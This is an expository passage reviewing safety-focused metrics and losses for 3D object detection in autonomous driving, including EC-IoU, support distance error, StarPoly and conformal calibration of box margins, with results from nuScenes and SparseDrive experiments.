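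Liao and colleagues trained FCOS3D, a single-camera detector, from scratch on a small part of nuScenes. After 20 passes through the data, the version with the IoGT term was about as accurate as the ordinary one, although its accuracy rose more slowly and fluctuated more. Its safety score was much higher and more stable. They then fine-tuned the detector for 10 passes on simulated parking scenes with pedestrians and tightly parked vehicles. The IoGT version again made about as many accurate predictions as the ordinary one, and far fewer unsafe ones. These results are curves from single comparisons on small data sets, and Liao and colleagues call for larger experiments.

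The 2026 paper uses a different objective, *EC-IoU*, which gives more weight to the parts of the label near the vehicle. A point at distance $\rho$ gets the weight $(\rho_G/\rho)^\alpha$, where $\rho_G$ is the distance to the label's centre. For a car 4.5 m long whose centre is 10 m away, $\alpha=2$ gives the near end a weight of 1.66 and the far end 0.67. A prediction of the right size has an EC-IoU of about 0.70 if it is 1 m too close and 0.57 if it is 1 m too far away, while the ordinary IoU is 0.64 in both cases. Unlike USC, EC-IoU still distinguishes between predictions that are already safe.

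Liao and colleagues fine-tuned two camera-based detectors with this loss for six passes through nuScenes, and trained the comparison versions for six more passes with their original loss. For PETR, the better of the two settings raised NDS from 52.07% to 52.52% and the combined safety score from 64.10% to 64.79%, which implies that average USC rose from 0.76 to 0.77. For PGD, the combined score rose from 64.19% to 65.36%, and mean average precision from 46.86% to 47.62%. Accuracy did not fall, but coverage improved only slightly.

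The effect on a complete driving system was larger. SparseDrive is a network that learns detection, prediction and planning together. Liao and colleagues added EC-IoU to its detection loss and averaged the results of ten training runs per version:

| Detection loss | NDS | EC-IoU | Collision rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 52.43% | 42.46% | 0.111% |
| With EC-IoU, $\alpha=2$ | 51.68% | 43.15% | 0.086% |
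| With EC-IoU, $\alpha=4$ | 51.46% | 43.25% | 0.078% |

The collision rate fell by 30%, but NDS also fell by one percentage point. The test used recorded drives, in which other road users can't react to the planned path, and collisions were rare to begin with.

Training for coverage makes unsafe boxes rarer but doesn't guarantee that any particular box contains its object. The loss is an average over the training data, so training can lower it while some boxes still cut off half a car. The accuracy term is smallest when the prediction matches the label exactly, and small errors around an exact match can put a box's edge inside the object as easily as outside it. A guarantee still needs a margin or a proof for the retrained detector, though retraining can reduce the margin needed, as it did for the walking robot.

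EC-IoU also revealed a problem with roadside sensors. At an intersection near Munich, adding roadside lidar to the vehicle's own lidar raised mean average precision from 57.0% to 67.5% for objects visible from the vehicle. When Liao and colleagues matched boxes by EC-IoU instead of IoU, it rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%. The roadside lidar helped the detector find objects, but the boxes tended to be slightly too far from the vehicle. With cameras and lidar together, the gain from roadside sensors shrank only from 9.2 to 7.5 points.

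### Errors measured from the driving path

*Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (Deng, Qi and colleagues, 2021), from Waymo and Google, also measured 3D boxes from the vehicle's point of view, a year before the first of these papers. It uses two distances. The lateral distance is measured from the line along which the vehicle is heading to the nearest point on the object's boundary, and determines whether the vehicle can pass. The longitudinal distance is measured the same way from the line through the vehicle at right angles to its heading, and determines when the vehicle must brake. The support distance error (SDE) is the true distance minus the distance to the predicted boundary. It is negative when part of the object is uncovered and positive when the prediction sticks out too far.

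For the overall error, Deng and colleagues drop the sign for simplicity and take the larger of the two absolute values, so a box that sticks out by 30 cm counts as much as one that is 30 cm short. A guarantee of coverage has to keep the sign, because only a box that is too short leaves part of the object exposed. In their criticism of IoU, however, Deng and colleagues note that a box that sticks out can make the car brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision. Liao and colleagues would call the same box safe. A detector that puts every box in front of the bumper would do very badly on SDE.

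They also avoid the label as far as possible, using the lidar points collected from an object over all the frames in which it appears as its true shape. Measured against these points, even the annotators' boxes have an average error of 6 cm within 5 m of the vehicle and 13 cm at 20 to 40 m, mostly because real cars have rounded corners. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that labels of moving objects can also be wrong because an object moves while the lidar scans it, which distorts its points. To find all the points that belong to an object, the paper's method extends the box at each end by 1 m plus the distance the object covers in one scan. At 30 m/s and ten scans a second, that is 4 m at each end.

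Deng and colleagues tested whether IoU predicts errors about collisions. They made the vehicle's own box 80% larger and recorded a collision whenever it overlapped an object's lidar points or a box from PV-RCNN, a leading lidar detector at the time. The average IoU was 0.903 when both the points and the boxes showed a collision, and 0.904 when only one did. The average SDE was 11.4 cm in the first group and 16.2 cm in the second, so SDE distinguished the groups. Using SDE also changed the order of the detectors. PointPillars, a simple and fast detector, had a much lower average precision than PV-RCNN by IoU (0.720 against 0.797), but a slightly higher one by SDE with extra weight for nearby objects (0.817 against 0.808).

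The SDE can also measure part of the overtaking problem. Deng and colleagues move the predicted boundary along with the object's true motion and calculate the SDE at the vehicle's position several seconds later. This counts sides that are hidden now but will matter later. A contour drawn tightly around the currently visible lidar points was more accurate than PV-RCNN's boxes at close range, but became much worse when they looked further ahead in time, because it lacked the hidden sides.

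StarPoly, the same paper's remedy, replaces each box with a polygon of 256 corners. The training loss penalises object points outside the polygon, gaps between the polygon and the visible points, and the polygon's size. Within 5 m, StarPoly reduced PV-RCNN's average error from 10.7 cm to 6.3 cm according to the results table, or to 8.6 cm according to the text. A tighter shape frees up road but loses the box's empty corners, which sometimes compensate for a misplaced side. Like the IoGT loss, the coverage term is an average, so it doesn't guarantee that the polygon covers any individual car.

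### Calibrated 3D boxes on the road

Calibrated margins for 3D boxes exist for furniture, and *COMMIT* certifies 3D boxes for cars in a simulator. For recorded street scenes, the closest coverage guarantees are for image boxes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) compares distribution-free guarantees for detectors, including ones for street images, railway signals and lung scans, but none for 3D boxes of road users.

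Several methods provide some of what such a guarantee would need. *Mutual Information-calibrated Conformal Feature Fusion for Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal 3D Object Detection* (2023) combines camera and lidar data and uses conformal inference to output uncertainty bounds with each 3D box. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) calibrates the uncertainty of 3D boxes on nuScenes so that it stays reliable in heavy rain or snow. This kind of calibration makes the stated uncertainty match the actual errors. That helps scale the margin added to a box, but it doesn't by itself ensure that the box contains its object with a chosen probability.

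The driving system in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) works closer to the planner, enlarging each obstacle according to the predicted uncertainty of its position on the ground. The network learns this uncertainty during training, and experiments by Timans and colleagues show that such estimates can be far off without calibration.

*α-OCC* (2024) divides the space around the car into small cubes instead of using boxes. It uses conformal prediction to guarantee that the system marks as occupied a chosen share of the cubes that contain people or cyclists. This protects rare classes, whose errors would have little effect on an average over all cubes. But the guarantee applies to cubes, not whole objects, so at 90% the missed 10% could be an arm or leg of many pedestrians, or all of a few.

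The viewpoint requirement would be fairly easy to calibrate. Multiplying all the coordinates of a 3D box, measured from the camera, by the same number below 1 moves the box closer and shrinks it, but leaves its image unchanged. A post-processor could therefore use one setting $t$ for both parts of the requirement. It would expand each box by a fraction $t$ of its size on every side, then multiply its coordinates by $1-t$. For each calibration object, engineers would record the smallest $t$ that puts the label inside the box or its shadow, then choose the margin by rank, as for the railway signals. Raising $t$ never uncovers anything, so the usual proof applies. With $t=0.08$, a box 40 m away would move 3.2 m closer and one 10 m away only 0.8 m, which suits detectors whose distance errors grow with distance.

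Such a margin would still need a limit on missed objects, and keeping to that limit at night or in bad weather can produce many false alarms. Taylor and colleagues calibrated the confidence threshold of a camera detector so that it would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for night images restored the limit but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. On photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds kept the misses just under 20% with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. Each false alarm in 3D would also cast a shadow that the planner would have to avoid.
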